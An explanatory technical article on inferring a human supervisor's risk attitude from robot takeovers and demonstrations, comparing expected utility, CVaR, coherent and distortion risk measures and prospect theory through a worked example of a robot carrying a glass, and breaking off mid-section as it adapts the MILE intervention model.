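# Modelling a human supervisor's risk attitude from takeovers and demonstrations

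## What is a supervisor's risk attitude, and why would a learning robot need to know it?

Risk attitude is the way a person values an uncertain outcome compared with its average. For example, a loss might average 2 euros but could be nothing or much more. A risk-neutral person would pay 2 euros to avoid it, a risk-averse person would pay more, and a risk-seeking person would pay less. Economists have long studied this trait in people who gamble, invest or buy insurance. It matters in robotics because robots can learn from the people who supervise them, and what those people do depends partly on how they weigh harm that might not happen.

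A supervisor is a person who watches an automated system and can take control of it. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) explain that as cars, helicopters and factory arms came to handle simple tasks by themselves, the human expert moved from doing the job to engaging and disengaging the autopilot. A takeover happens when the supervisor assumes control or stops the machine, as when a driver grabs the wheel of a car drifting towards the kerb or a cook pulls a robot arm back from a hot pan. Often nothing has gone wrong yet. Bıyık (2025) notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that people may stop a robot because they anticipate an error. They are then acting on a guess about the future, and their attitude to risk influences the decision.

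### How a robot learns what a person wants

A robot follows a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. Engineers judge a policy with a reward function, which gives each outcome a number (higher is better), or a cost function, which does the same for harm (higher is worse). If a robot serves one person, the numbers should match that person's task preferences, meaning how good or bad the person considers each outcome.

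Few people could write such numbers down. An owner wants the dishes put away quickly and none of them broken, but could hardly say how many minutes of delay a chipped cup is worth. Researchers therefore try to infer the numbers from behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A robot could also simply copy what the person does, but Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) explain in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* that knowing the underlying preferences allows predictions in new situations, which a policy copied from one task does not.

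Working backwards requires an assumption about how preferences turn into behaviour, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the behavioural model. The simplest model assumes that the person always chooses the best option. Since people make mistakes, many researchers use Boltzmann choice instead. It multiplies each option's average reward by a coefficient for how reliably the person chooses, and makes the probability of picking that option proportional to the exponential of the result. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the person chooses completely at random when the coefficient is zero, and always takes the best option in the limit as the coefficient goes to infinity. The random part of the decision, which the model does not explain, is called choice noise. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli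 and Dragan (2020) offer one justification for the formula by deriving it for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best, while assuming as little else about the person as possible.

Boltzmann choice allows for mistakes but still values each option by its average payoff, so a certain gain and a gamble with the same average are equally attractive. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give a case where this fails. A person can take $100 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $130. The gamble averages $104, yet people tend to take the $100. Adding choice noise does not fix the prediction, because noise can at most make the two options equally likely to be chosen.

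### A glass and four explanations

A robot is carrying a glass across a kitchen. It will drop the glass with probability 0.02, and a drop costs 100 in whatever units the supervisor uses. A safe arrival costs nothing. The supervisor can take over and carry the glass herself, without any danger of a drop, at a certain cost of 3 for the effort and the interruption. If she lets the robot continue, the average loss is

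0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0 = 2.

A risk-neutral supervisor would let the robot continue. This one takes over.

Once could be a slip. With the coefficient set to 1, Boltzmann choice gives the takeover a probability of about 0.27, so nobody should read much into a single case. Suppose, though, that she takes over nine times out of ten. No coefficient can account for that, since the formula never gives the option with the worse average more than an even chance. Some part of the description does not fit her, and there are four candidates:

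- She is risk-averse. She accepts every number above, but a 2 per cent chance of losing 100 weighs more with her than a certain loss of 3.
- She values the glass above 150. At exactly 150 the average loss would be 3, which is what a takeover costs.
- She finds takeovers cheaper than 2, perhaps because she is standing beside the robot with nothing else to do.
- She believes the drop probability exceeds 0.03, perhaps because she has seen the robot fumble a cup that morning.

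Two small effects together can be enough to cause a takeover. A supervisor who values the glass at 120 and estimates the probability of a drop at 0.026 expects an average loss of 3.12, and takes over without being risk-averse.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) identify much the same influences in *MILE*, using the example of a robot that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. The decision also depends on what the person expects the robot to do and how much effort a takeover requires. Stakes, beliefs and effort can all be entered in the sum above as different numbers, but risk attitude cannot. If the supervisor and a risk-neutral robot agree on every number and still disagree about what to do, the remaining difference is the supervisor's risk attitude.

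The distinction matters in practice. Suppose the robot could also carry the glass slowly, with no danger of dropping it but a penalty of 2.5 for the delay.

If the supervisor is risk-averse, the robot should take the slow option, since she would rather lose 2.5 for certain than face the gamble. It should be just as careful when carrying soup over a white carpet, and in any other task where it must choose between a small certain loss and a small chance of serious harm. Her risk aversion should not change the robot's choices when there is no uncertainty. Lazzati and Metelli (2024) prove in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that, in their model of a risk-sensitive person, risk attitude does not affect which behaviour is best when every action has a fixed result.

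A supervisor who values the glass at 160 also wants it carried slowly, because at that value the average loss at full speed is 3.2. But her takeovers reflect the value of this particular glass, so the robot can still carry a vase worth 100 at full speed. The higher value also matters when nothing is uncertain. If a tray tips and the robot can catch either the glass or a bowl worth 120, it should catch the glass for her, but the bowl for the risk-averse supervisor, who values the glass at 100.

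If each takeover were a loss of only 1 to her, slowing down would be a mistake, because the robot would lose 2.5 to avoid an average loss of 2. It should keep its speed and offer her the glass whenever she is nearby. When she leaves the room, it should carry on as before.

If she thinks the drop probability is 0.04, she and the robot disagree about a fact, and the robot should check its estimate before it changes anything else. She may have noticed that the glass is wet, in which case the robot should raise its estimate and slow down. If the robot's estimate of 0.02 is right, it doesn't need to change its aims, and seeing its record of past carries may persuade her to stop taking over.

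A learner that knows only Boltzmann choice over averages cannot take the first of these options. Jeon and colleagues argue that when a person switches a robot off in a panic, the robot should conclude that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward. That reasoning fails for the glass if the supervisor is risk-averse. If the learner is given the drop probability and the penalty for a takeover, and the Boltzmann coefficient is 1, it has to value the glass at about 260 to explain why the supervisor takes over nine times in ten. It would then let a bowl worth 200 break to save the glass, which is actually worth 100.

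Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, describe this error generally as a learned reward that mixes up what people value with how they weight uncertainty. For that reason, Lazzati and Metelli want to represent the task and the risk attitude separately, which makes the reward easier to interpret and helps the learner predict what the person will choose in new situations. Singh and colleagues add a safety argument. A robot that shares a road with people and wrongly assumes they are risk-neutral will mispredict them, possibly with catastrophic results. All of this requires a formula for risk attitude, and several exist. It also requires a way to tell risk attitude apart from the other three explanations, which is much harder to find.

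### What takeovers show and what demonstrations show

A robot can learn about its supervisor from demonstrations and intervention data. In a demonstration, the supervisor performs the task from the start. Intervention data record when the supervisor took over, when they did not, and what they did while in control.

Demonstrations and takeovers differ first in how many options the person had. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among all the courses the person could have followed, and switching a robot off as a choice between the robot staying where it is and continuing what it was doing. A demonstration therefore tends to rule out more candidate rewards. A supervisor who carries the glass herself shows how fast she walks, how she grips the glass and how far she stays from the edge of the rug, and each of these involves a trade-off between time and safety. If she stops the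 robot instead, she shows only that she preferred a halt to what she expected to happen otherwise.

Intervention data partly make up for this with quantity, because the moments without a takeover count too. Spencer and colleagues treat them as implicit approval: as long as the supervisor leaves the robot alone, its behaviour is good enough, even if she would have done something else. Moments with and without a takeover can then set lower and upper limits on how much she values an object. Suppose the probability of dropping a glass is 0.01 on some days, when she lets the robot continue, and 0.02 on others, when she takes over. If she is risk-neutral, knows these probabilities and counts a takeover as a loss of 3, then she values the glass at no more than 300, because she let the robot continue, and at no less than 150, because she took over. The inference holds only if she was watching and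 able to step in, since the record would look the same if she had been looking at her phone instead of approving.

The takeover threshold is how much worse the robot's expected course must look than the supervisor's own before she takes over. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) similarly treats the timing of a correction as a sign of how much error a person will tolerate. It also cites earlier work by the same group, which found that people tend to step in earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot looks more competent. The threshold can therefore change with the supervisor's impression of the robot even if her preferences stay the same.

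Intervention data also have a gap that more observation cannot fill, because a successful takeover removes the evidence that would have shown whether it was necessary. If the supervisor had let the robot continue on a hundred occasions when she took over, it would have broken two glasses on average. The record contains a hundred intact glasses and does not mark the ones she saved. By the original numbers, she gave up 300 to avoid an average loss of 200, but if the true drop probability was 0.04, she avoided an average loss of 400 and taking over was worthwhile. Her takeovers alone cannot establish which probability is correct.

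Demonstrations have a different gap, because a competent person seldom gets into the situations where a half-trained robot ends up. A robot that learns only from demonstrations makes small errors, which carry it into states the demonstrator never visited, and there it makes larger ones. Takeovers happen in those states, and what the supervisor does next shows the robot how to recover. But Spencer and colleagues point out that a robot that learns only to imitate recoveries may become good at recovering and remain arbitrarily bad at staying out of trouble. How early the supervisor acts also determines what kind of data the robot gets, ranging from what are in effect demonstrations, if the supervisor tolerates nothing and is always in control, to no corrections, if the supervisor tolerates everything.

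Takeovers are also a rougher guide to people's preferences than demonstrations. Supervisors inherit a situation they did not choose, often with the arm in an awkward position and little time to think, so a clumsy rescue of the glass is poor evidence of how they would like it carried. Two recent works plan for this. *Q-OIL* (2026) finds takeovers less efficient than demonstrations, relative to the length of the best course, and uses the corrections only as soft guidance. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots under remote control, assumes that the quality of takeovers will be mixed.

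For studying risk attitude, the most important difference between demonstrations and takeovers may be what each leaves out. If a person carries a glass slowly in a demonstration, it is probably because she values it highly, dislikes the risk, or doubts her own hands. If she takes the glass from the robot, her decision also depends on the effort of taking over and her opinion of the robot. But only the takeover shows how much risk she will accept from a machine, which a robot cannot infer from how carefully she carries the glass herself.

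## How do risk measures and prospect theory describe a cautious choice?

The supervisor in the kitchen gave up 3 to avoid an average loss of 2. A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. To describe her as risk-averse, a modeller needs one that gives a number above 3 for the robot's course, which has a 2 per cent chance of losing 100. The ordinary average is a risk measure, but it gives 2. Of the alternatives, expected utility changes the 100 in the product 0.02 × 100, CVaR and related measures change the 0.02, and prospect theory changes both.

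### Expected utility

In expected utility theory, a person converts each loss into a disutility, a measure of how much it hurts, and then takes the ordinary average of the disutilities. If disutility grows faster than the loss, the person is risk-averse. A common choice is the exponential curve

d(x) = exp(kx) − 1,

where x is the loss and k sets how sharply the curve bends. The certain loss that would hurt exactly as much as the gamble is then

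(1/k) × ln(average of exp(kx)).

With k = 0.01, the robot's course is as bad as a certain loss of

100 × ln(0.98 + 0.02 × exp(1)) ≈ 3.4,

so the supervisor takes over. Below a k of about 0.0078 she would let the robot continue.

This rule, also known as entropic risk, has long been popular in decision theory and control, but it gives odd results when the stakes change. Suppose the robot carries something worth 1,000 instead of 100, with the same 2 per cent chance of a drop. The average loss is 20, yet a supervisor with k = 0.01 would accept a certain loss of 609 to avoid the risk. For a cup worth 10, the average loss is 0.2 and she would accept a certain loss of only 0.21, which is almost risk-neutral.

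Singh and colleagues trace the problem to a theorem the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000, which shows that slight risk aversion over moderate stakes implies unrealistically strong risk aversion over large ones. The supervisor with k = 0.01 would refuse an even chance of losing 10 or gaining 11, which is plausible. But she would also refuse an even chance of losing 70 or gaining any amount, even a million. Rabin's argument applies when the curve is defined over a person's total wealth and the person would refuse the small bet at any level of wealth. A curve defined over gains and losses from the person's current position can avoid this result, because a kink at zero is enough to make the person refuse small bets, and the rest of the curve can stay nearly straight.

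### CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α leaves the losses as they are and averages them over only the worst fraction α of cases. If the robot carried the glass a hundred times and broke it twice, the worst twenty carries, for α = 0.2, would be the two breakages and eighteen safe arrivals. Their average loss is 200 / 20 = 10, which is more than 3, so the supervisor takes over.

The general formula for an uncertain cost Z is

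CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over ν of { ν + (1/α) × average of max(Z − ν, 0) }.

For the glass, the minimum is at ν = 0, which gives (1/0.2) × 0.02 × 100 = 10. Many papers use a shorter definition, the average of all costs at or above a cut-off that separates the worst fraction α from the rest, but it works only when costs vary continuously. For the glass, the cut-off is zero and every carry costs at least zero, so the shorter definition averages over all carries and gives 2.

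At α = 1, CVaR is the average loss, and as α approaches zero it becomes the worst-case loss. A certain loss of 3 has a CVaR of 3 at every α. The robot's course has a CVaR of 2/α when α is at least 0.02, and 100 below that. The supervisor therefore takes over at any α below two thirds, so we can infer little about how cautious she is from a single takeover.

An older measure, value at risk, uses the cut-off itself as the measure of risk. At the same level it values the robot's course at zero, and it would still do so if the glass were worth a billion. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for banks, as Majumdar and Pavone (2017) recall in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*

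### Coherent risk measures and the risk envelope

CVaR belongs to a larger family. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent:

- Monotonicity: if one course costs no more than another whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost of 5 adds exactly 5 to the risk.
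- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two uncertain costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Several familiar risk measures are not coherent. Entropic risk violates positive homogeneity, since making the glass ten times as valuable raised the risk from 3.4 to 609, which is much more than tenfold. Value at risk violates subadditivity. If two robots each carry a glass and drop it independently with probability 0.02, value at risk at α = 0.025 is zero for each robot alone but 100 for the pair, because the chance of at least one drop is nearly 0.04, which is above α.

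Robot designers often add the variance of the cost to its average, but this sum violates even monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first controller's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the first is never worse. But the first's average plus variance is 3.75, against about 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimizing that sum would choose the second.

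A theorem gives the four properties a second meaning. A risk measure is coherent exactly when it is a worst-case average over some fixed set of probability distributions (the set must be closed, bounded and convex):

ρ(Z) = the maximum, over all q in the set, of the average of Z under q.

The set is called the risk envelope. For CVaR, it contains every distribution that multiplies no probability by more than 1/α, as Godbout and Durand (2025) set out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. At α = 0.2 that limit is five, so the worst distribution for the glass raises the drop probability from 0.02 to 0.1, and the average loss is again 10. A modeller could choose a different envelope, such as every drop probability between 0.01 and 0.05. The worst average loss would then be 5, and the model would still predict a takeover.

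The theorem makes coherent measures easy to compute with, but it also brings back a difficulty from the kitchen example. A supervisor who accepts the 0.02 probability of a drop and uses CVaR at α = 0.2 behaves, with this glass, exactly like a risk-neutral supervisor who believes the robot drops one glass in ten. Their behaviour would differ if they benefited from a drop. Offered a bet that pays 100 if the glass breaks, the second supervisor would value it at 10, but the first would value it at zero because the bet pays nothing in her worst 20 per cent of cases.

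### Distortion risk measures

Another way to generalise CVaR is to let a curve decide how much weight each part of the cost distribution receives. Bernard, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*, trace these distortion risk measures to the economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice and to Shaun Wang's work on insurance premiums. For a cost that is never negative, the formula is

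ρ(Z) = ∫ h(P(Z > t)) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity,

where the distortion function h never decreases and satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. With h(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average. For the glass, the probability of losing more than t is 0.02 for every t below 100 and zero afterwards, so the integral is 100 × h(0.02). CVaR uses h(p) = min(p/α, 1), which at α = 0.2 gives 0.02 a weight of 0.1.

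Other curves describe attitudes that no single α can. A supervisor might care equally about the overall average and the average of the worst fifth of cases. She would value the robot's course at (2 + 10) / 2 = 6. CVaR at α = 1/3 also gives 6, but for an even chance of losing 7 it gives 7, while her value is 5.25. Majumdar and Pavone report that every distortion measure, in their sense of the term, is a weighted mixture of CVaRs, as hers is. They use the term narrowly, for coherent measures that meet two further conditions. Combining two costs that always rise and fall together must not lower the measured risk, and the measure must depend only on the probabilities of the costs, not on the events that cause them.

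Bernard and colleagues use the wider definition given above, which also covers people who are not risk-averse. The shape of h determines the risk attitude it describes. As Huang and Wang (2024) summarise in *Coherent risk measures and uniform integrability*, a distortion measure is coherent exactly when h is concave (the curve never bends upwards), and a concave h never assigns a cost a value below its average. A supervisor with a concave h may therefore be cautious or risk-neutral, but not risk-seeking.

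In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) allow still more freedom, with curves that can go down as well as up. They argue that people's real concerns, such as limiting how much outcomes vary, often fall outside the coherent class. With this freedom, however, many curves fit the same behaviour, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different distortion functions can rank the available options identically. In the kitchen, for example, every curve that gives 0.02 a weight above 0.03 predicts a takeover.

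### Cumulative prospect theory

Psychologists started from what people choose, and only then looked for a formula. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, presented cumulative prospect theory (CPT), in which a person judges each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often the way things stand now. The value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x.

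The exponent below 1 means that each further unit matters less than the one before. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, because a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. A weighting function then replaces the probability. For losses it is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

For gains, the formula uses 0.61 instead of 0.69. All these numbers are medians from 25 graduate students, who made many choices between a gamble and a guaranteed amount.

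Cumulative weighting matters when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose the robot might also chip the glass, with probability 0.05 and a loss of 20. The weight on the chip is the weight of losing at least 20 minus the weight of losing more than 20, or w(0.07) − w(0.02) ≈ 0.137 − 0.062 = 0.075. An earlier version of prospect theory weighted each probability separately, and could therefore favour an option that was plainly worse.

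For the original glass, take the supervisor's reference point to be the state in which nothing is lost. The weight of the 0.02 chance is about 0.062, and the two courses compare as follows (larger numbers are worse):

- robot continues: 0.062 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ 8.1
- takeover: 2.25 × 3^0.88 ≈ 5.9

She takes over. In terms of certain losses, she finds the robot's course about as bad as losing 4.3.

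The prediction depends entirely on the weighting function. The value function alone makes her less cautious, since it shrinks large losses more than small ones, and with the true probability of 0.02 the robot's course would come to only 2.6. The weighting roughly triples the probability, which reverses the result. But the weighting function is least reliable at probabilities as small as 0.02. Tversky and Kahneman recommend it for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. They warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether, and a supervisor who neglects this one will leave the robot alone.

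The students' answers point towards overweighting. The median student treated a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $8, and a 1 per cent chance of losing $400 as equal to a certain loss of $14. The expected losses are $5 and $4.

### Where CVaR and prospect theory disagree

CVaR and CPT both predict that the supervisor will take the glass, so this example cannot show which model describes her better. A more likely but smaller loss can distinguish them. Suppose the robot is carrying a stack of plastic tubs and has an even chance of spilling them. The mess would cost 7, and a takeover still costs 3.

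The average loss is 3.5, so a risk-neutral supervisor takes over. A supervisor who uses CVaR also takes over, whatever her α, because the average of the worst cases is never below the average of all cases. At α = 0.2, she assigns the robot's course a loss of 7. Every coherent risk measure whose envelope includes the true probabilities gives at least 3.5.

CPT predicts that she waits. The weight of an even chance is about 0.45, and before loss aversion the comparison is

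0.45 × 7^0.88 ≈ 2.5 against 3^0.88 ≈ 2.6.

Loss aversion multiplies both sides by 2.25, so it does not change which is larger. The table below gives the certain loss equivalent to the robot's course under each model. A model predicts a takeover when this loss is above 3.

| Model | 2% chance of losing 100 | 50% chance of losing 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Expected utility, k = 0.01 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
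| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| CPT | 4.3 | 2.9 |

The difference requires both CPT's probability weighting and its curved value function. If the supervisor weighted probabilities as CPT describes but counted losses at their actual size, the weighted loss for the tubs would be 0.45 × 7 ≈ 3.2 and she would take over. She would also take over if she had the curved value function but used the true probability. Together, they make a likely loss look slightly better than a certain one. For the glass, the weighting has the opposite effect, because people overweight rare events and underweight likely ones.

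Tversky and Kahneman describe a fourfold pattern: people are usually cautious about unlikely losses and willing to gamble on likely ones, and with gains they do the reverse. In their experiment, 80 per cent of choices about unlikely losses were risk-averse, while 87 per cent of choices about likely losses were risk-seeking. The gap between the average loss and the certain loss people treat as equivalent widens as the loss becomes more probable. The median student treated a 90 per cent chance of losing $200 as equal to a certain loss of $155, though the average loss is $180.

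For the tubs, however, CPT only slightly favours waiting. If the supervisor chooses with Boltzmann noise and a coefficient of 1, CPT predicts that she waits 56 per cent of the time, so a modeller would need many such choices to detect the preference. CVaR at α = 0.2 predicts that she waits about 2 per cent of the time, which is much easier to rule out. Small changes to the CPT formula can also reverse its prediction. Kwon and colleagues, who use CPT to predict the behaviour of people working with robots, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. If a safe arrival counts as a gain of zero, this raises the weight on the spill from 0.45 to 0.52, and CPT then favours taking over.

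The reference point can also reverse the prediction. Suppose the supervisor has planned to carry the tubs herself, so the effort of 3 already feels spent. Leaving the robot alone now offers an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 4. Loss aversion no longer cancels out, because the comparison contains both a gain and a loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the gamble is worth 1.1 − 3.5 = −2.4 and a takeover is worth zero, so CPT predicts that she takes over. No coherent risk measure can represent this change, because translation invariance means that subtracting 3 from every cost doesn't affect the choice. CPT can represent it, but only if the modeller knows the supervisor's reference point, which the theory gives no formula for finding.

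CPT also casts doubt on whether one number can capture a person's caution. Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking in their data, and a student's caution about unlikely losses barely predicted the same student's caution about likely ones. Some of that may be noise, since answers to the same question in different sessions had a correlation of only 0.55. Still, an α that fits a supervisor's behaviour around glasses may poorly predict her behaviour around tubs.

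### When nobody knows the probability

So far we have assumed that the supervisor knows the chance of a drop. With a new robot, she may have only a vague idea of that chance, and people treat vague chances differently from known ones. Decision theorists call a gamble with known probabilities risky and one with unknown probabilities ambiguous.

The classic illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $10, and they still prefer it when black wins instead. Under expected utility, the first choice implies that they think fewer than half the balls in the second urn are red, and the second choice implies that they think more than half are. No utility function can remove this contradiction, because the two choices imply inconsistent probabilities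 regardless of how much people value $10.

A risk envelope accounts for this easily. If a person considers any share of red balls from 30 to 70 per cent possible in the second urn, the worst average prize there is $3 whichever colour wins, compared with $5 in the first urn. Similarly, a supervisor might leave a familiar robot alone at a drop probability of 0.02, yet take over from a new one for which 0.02 is only her best guess. Singh and colleagues consider it an advantage that coherent measures cover both risk and ambiguity. It is also a drawback for anyone who wants to know which of the two made the supervisor act, since either could produce a wide envelope.

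A distortion measure with one fixed curve cannot represent Ellsberg's result, because it depends only on the probabilities it receives. CPT can, if the modeller uses a different weighting function for each source of uncertainty. This flexibility is useful because, as Tversky and Kahneman note, people often prefer a vague bet in an area they know well to a matched bet on pure chance. If this holds in the kitchen, a supervisor may tolerate more uncertainty about her own hands than about the robot's, even when the chance of a drop is the same.

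### Once for the whole task, or again at every step

Carrying a glass takes time, so a supervisor can reconsider the plan along the way. The plan that is best on average at the start remains the best later, but with CVaR, reconsidering can change the plan a lot.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example with α = 0.1. A person makes a move that brings a reward of 2 nine times out of ten. In the tenth case she must choose between zero for certain and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1. Judged from the start, that tenth case is the entire worst 10 per cent of outcomes, so she compares the two options by their averages. The gamble averages 0.7 and the certain option zero, so she plans to gamble. But if the tenth case happens and she applies α = 0.1 afresh, she considers only the worst tenth of the gamble, which is a loss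 of 2, and takes the certain zero instead.

Gagne and Dayan distinguish this "fixed" approach from two consistent ones. A "precommitted" person keeps to the judgement she made at the start. In the example, this means raising α from 0.1 to 1 once the bad case has arrived, so she stops being cautious at that point because her plan already allowed for the bad case. A "nested" person applies CVaR to the last step, then to the result at the step before, and so on back to the start.

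Nesting can make a person far more cautious at the same α. Suppose the robot drops the glass only if it first stumbles, with probability 0.1, and then loses its grip, with probability 0.2. The probability of a drop is still 0.02. If the supervisor judges the robot's course once at α = 0.2, and cannot step in later, the course counts as 10. If the supervisor judges it step by step, a stumble counts as 100, because drops make up the entire worst fifth of what can follow. Half of the worst fifth of cases at the start contain a stumble, so the whole course counts as 50.

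A value of α therefore means little until the modeller specifies how the supervisor applies it. If the supervisor reassesses risk at every step, she may take over halfway through a course she accepted at the start. A learner that assumes she judges only once would wrongly attribute the takeover to another cause. Existing evidence does not settle which approach people take. Gagne and Dayan fitted CVaR to 792 people playing a two-step game, but all three versions gave equivalent results because the game was too simple to distinguish them.

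Judging the whole task once also makes planning harder, because the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far. Researchers had hoped to avoid this by tracking a risk level that changes from step to step, and then to train one policy that is best for every starting level. Godbout and Durand prove that for some tasks no such policy exists, and they recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

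### Predicting a supervisor and acting for her

Tversky and Kahneman offer CPT as a description of what people do, and they expected it to be approximate. The case of the tubs therefore does not count against it, as it would if CPT were a rule for good decisions. The four coherence properties, by contrast, began as requirements for a sensible measure. Majumdar and Pavone justify them for robots by imagining a certification agency that demands a deposit before a robot may operate. The agency should not demand a larger deposit for a robot whose costs are lower in every outcome, and it should double the deposit if every cost doubles. The argument assumes that all costs are in money, which suits a broken glass better than an irritating interruption. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that the properties about combining costs make sense for low-level control, where a humanoid robot cannot treat keeping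 its torso upright and directing its gaze as separate tasks.

Researchers can still use a coherent measure to describe people, as Singh and colleagues do, but its properties then become claims about behaviour that may be false. A modeller who assumes them rules out in advance the possibility that a supervisor knows the odds and leaves the tubs to the robot.

A robot that only needs to predict the supervisor should use whichever model predicts her best, even if it makes her look inconsistent. But a robot that chooses on her behalf needs a reason to copy her risk attitude. If it copied her attitude to the tubs, she would lose 350 on average over a hundred such choices, instead of 300 with takeovers, and describing the same costs differently could change what it did. Her caution about the glass is also a mistake if judged by averages alone, but she might defend it if someone showed her the sums,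 as people do when they buy insurance.

Majumdar and Pavone suggest that a robot could learn a distortion measure from how people evaluate risk and then use it to make its own decisions. Because they require the measure to be coherent, the robot could adopt the supervisor's caution about glasses but not her willingness to gamble on tubs.

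## How do models predict when a supervisor takes over, and where does risk enter?

To predict whether a supervisor will take over, a modeller needs a risk measure and a rule that compares the risk of the robot's course with that of the supervisor's alternative. The rule must also allow for some randomness in the supervisor's choice. Roboticists have proposed several such rules, some to help robots learn from takeovers and others to simulate supervisors, since experiments with real ones are slow and expensive. The main rules compare averages, so they describe a risk-neutral supervisor.

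### Comparing the robot's course with one's own

In MILE, the model proposed by Korkmaz and Bıyık, the supervisor has to decide before she sees the robot's next move. She has an action of her own in mind, and she has a mental model of the robot, meaning a set of expectations about what it will do. She takes over if her own action looks better by a large enough margin. For a given intended action, the probability of a takeover is

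Φ((value of her action − average value of the actions she expects from the robot − c) / σ).

The value of an action is the average total reward that follows from it, c is the margin, and σ is the amount of choice noise. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability, giving 0.5 at zero, about 0.84 at 1 and about 0.16 at −1. The full model averages over the actions she might have in mind, weighted by Boltzmann choice.

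Take the glass again. If the supervisor carries it herself, she loses nothing except the effort of 3, which goes into c. Leaving it to the robot has a value of −2. With a noise of 5, the probability of a takeover is

Φ((0 + 2 − 3) / 5) = Φ(−0.2) ≈ 0.42.

This treats the whole carry as one decision. MILE applies the formula at every time step, and a 0.42 chance at each of ten independent steps would make a takeover almost certain. To keep the total chance at 0.42, the chance at each step would have to be about 0.05.

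Korkmaz and Bıyık describe c as depending on the effort a takeover requires, but they set both c and σ by hand for each task. In simulation, they tuned c so that takeovers took up less than 30 per cent of the time, using 3 for a moon-landing game and 150 for a button-pressing task. Under Boltzmann choice with a coefficient of 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log-probabilities. MILE can therefore work from the person's policy without knowing the reward, but its c is measured in units of log-probability, not harm. On the real robot, c was 70 and σ was 100, so the takeover probability is Φ(−0.7) ≈ 0.24 when the person's action is no better than what she expects from the robot.

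*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler rule to simulate supervisors. If the value of the supervisor's action exceeds that of the robot's by more than δ, she takes over with a high probability, such as 0.95. Otherwise she takes over with the remaining probability, 0.05. With δ = 3, a simulated supervisor who judges by averages would leave the glass to the robot 95 per cent of the time. Unlike MILE, the rule realistically allows a supervisor to judge better than she performs, because the value function she uses to judge the robot need not match the policy she follows once in control.

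Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not fully represent real people, so they also tried their learning method with a human operator. With the operator's takeovers, the robot learned within 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, but the experiment did not test whether the operator followed the rule.

Both rules are risk-neutral because they consider only the average outcome of the robot's course. Suppose one robot always scratches the glass, a loss of 2, and another has a 2 per cent chance of breaking it, a loss of 100. The average loss is the same, so MILE gives a takeover probability of 0.42 for both. The automated supervisor in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also compares averages, picking the controller with the highest expected return after subtracting a penalty for calling help. Averaging is a design choice for an automated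 supervisor, but using it to model a human assumes that the person is risk-neutral, which may be wrong.

Some systems use a quantity called risk to decide when the robot should ask for help, rather than to predict when the supervisor will take over. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), the robot asks for help when its own estimate of risk passes a threshold, which depends on how much of the time the supervisor is willing to help. If she allows 10 per cent, the threshold is the risk level that a tenth of the robot's past situations exceeded. Even a very cautious supervisor would get a high threshold if she had little time.

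### Replacing the average with a risk measure

A search in December 2026 found no published model that fits CVaR or prospect theory to takeover records. The rule below is therefore derived from MILE rather than from data on people.

A risk-sensitive version of MILE has to replace two averages. In the formula, the supervisor averages over the actions she expects from the robot. The value of each action is itself an average over what might happen next. Suppose she is certain that the robot will carry the glass at full speed. There is then only one action to consider, and its value of −2 already combines the drops and the safe arrivals. Applying CVaR only to the list of expected actions would therefore leave the takeover probability at 0.42.

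The modeller therefore needs the whole distribution of losses from the robot's course, including both what the robot might do and what might follow. If ρ is the supervisor's risk measure, the rule becomes

Φ((ρ(loss if the robot continues) − ρ(loss if she takes over) − c) / σ).

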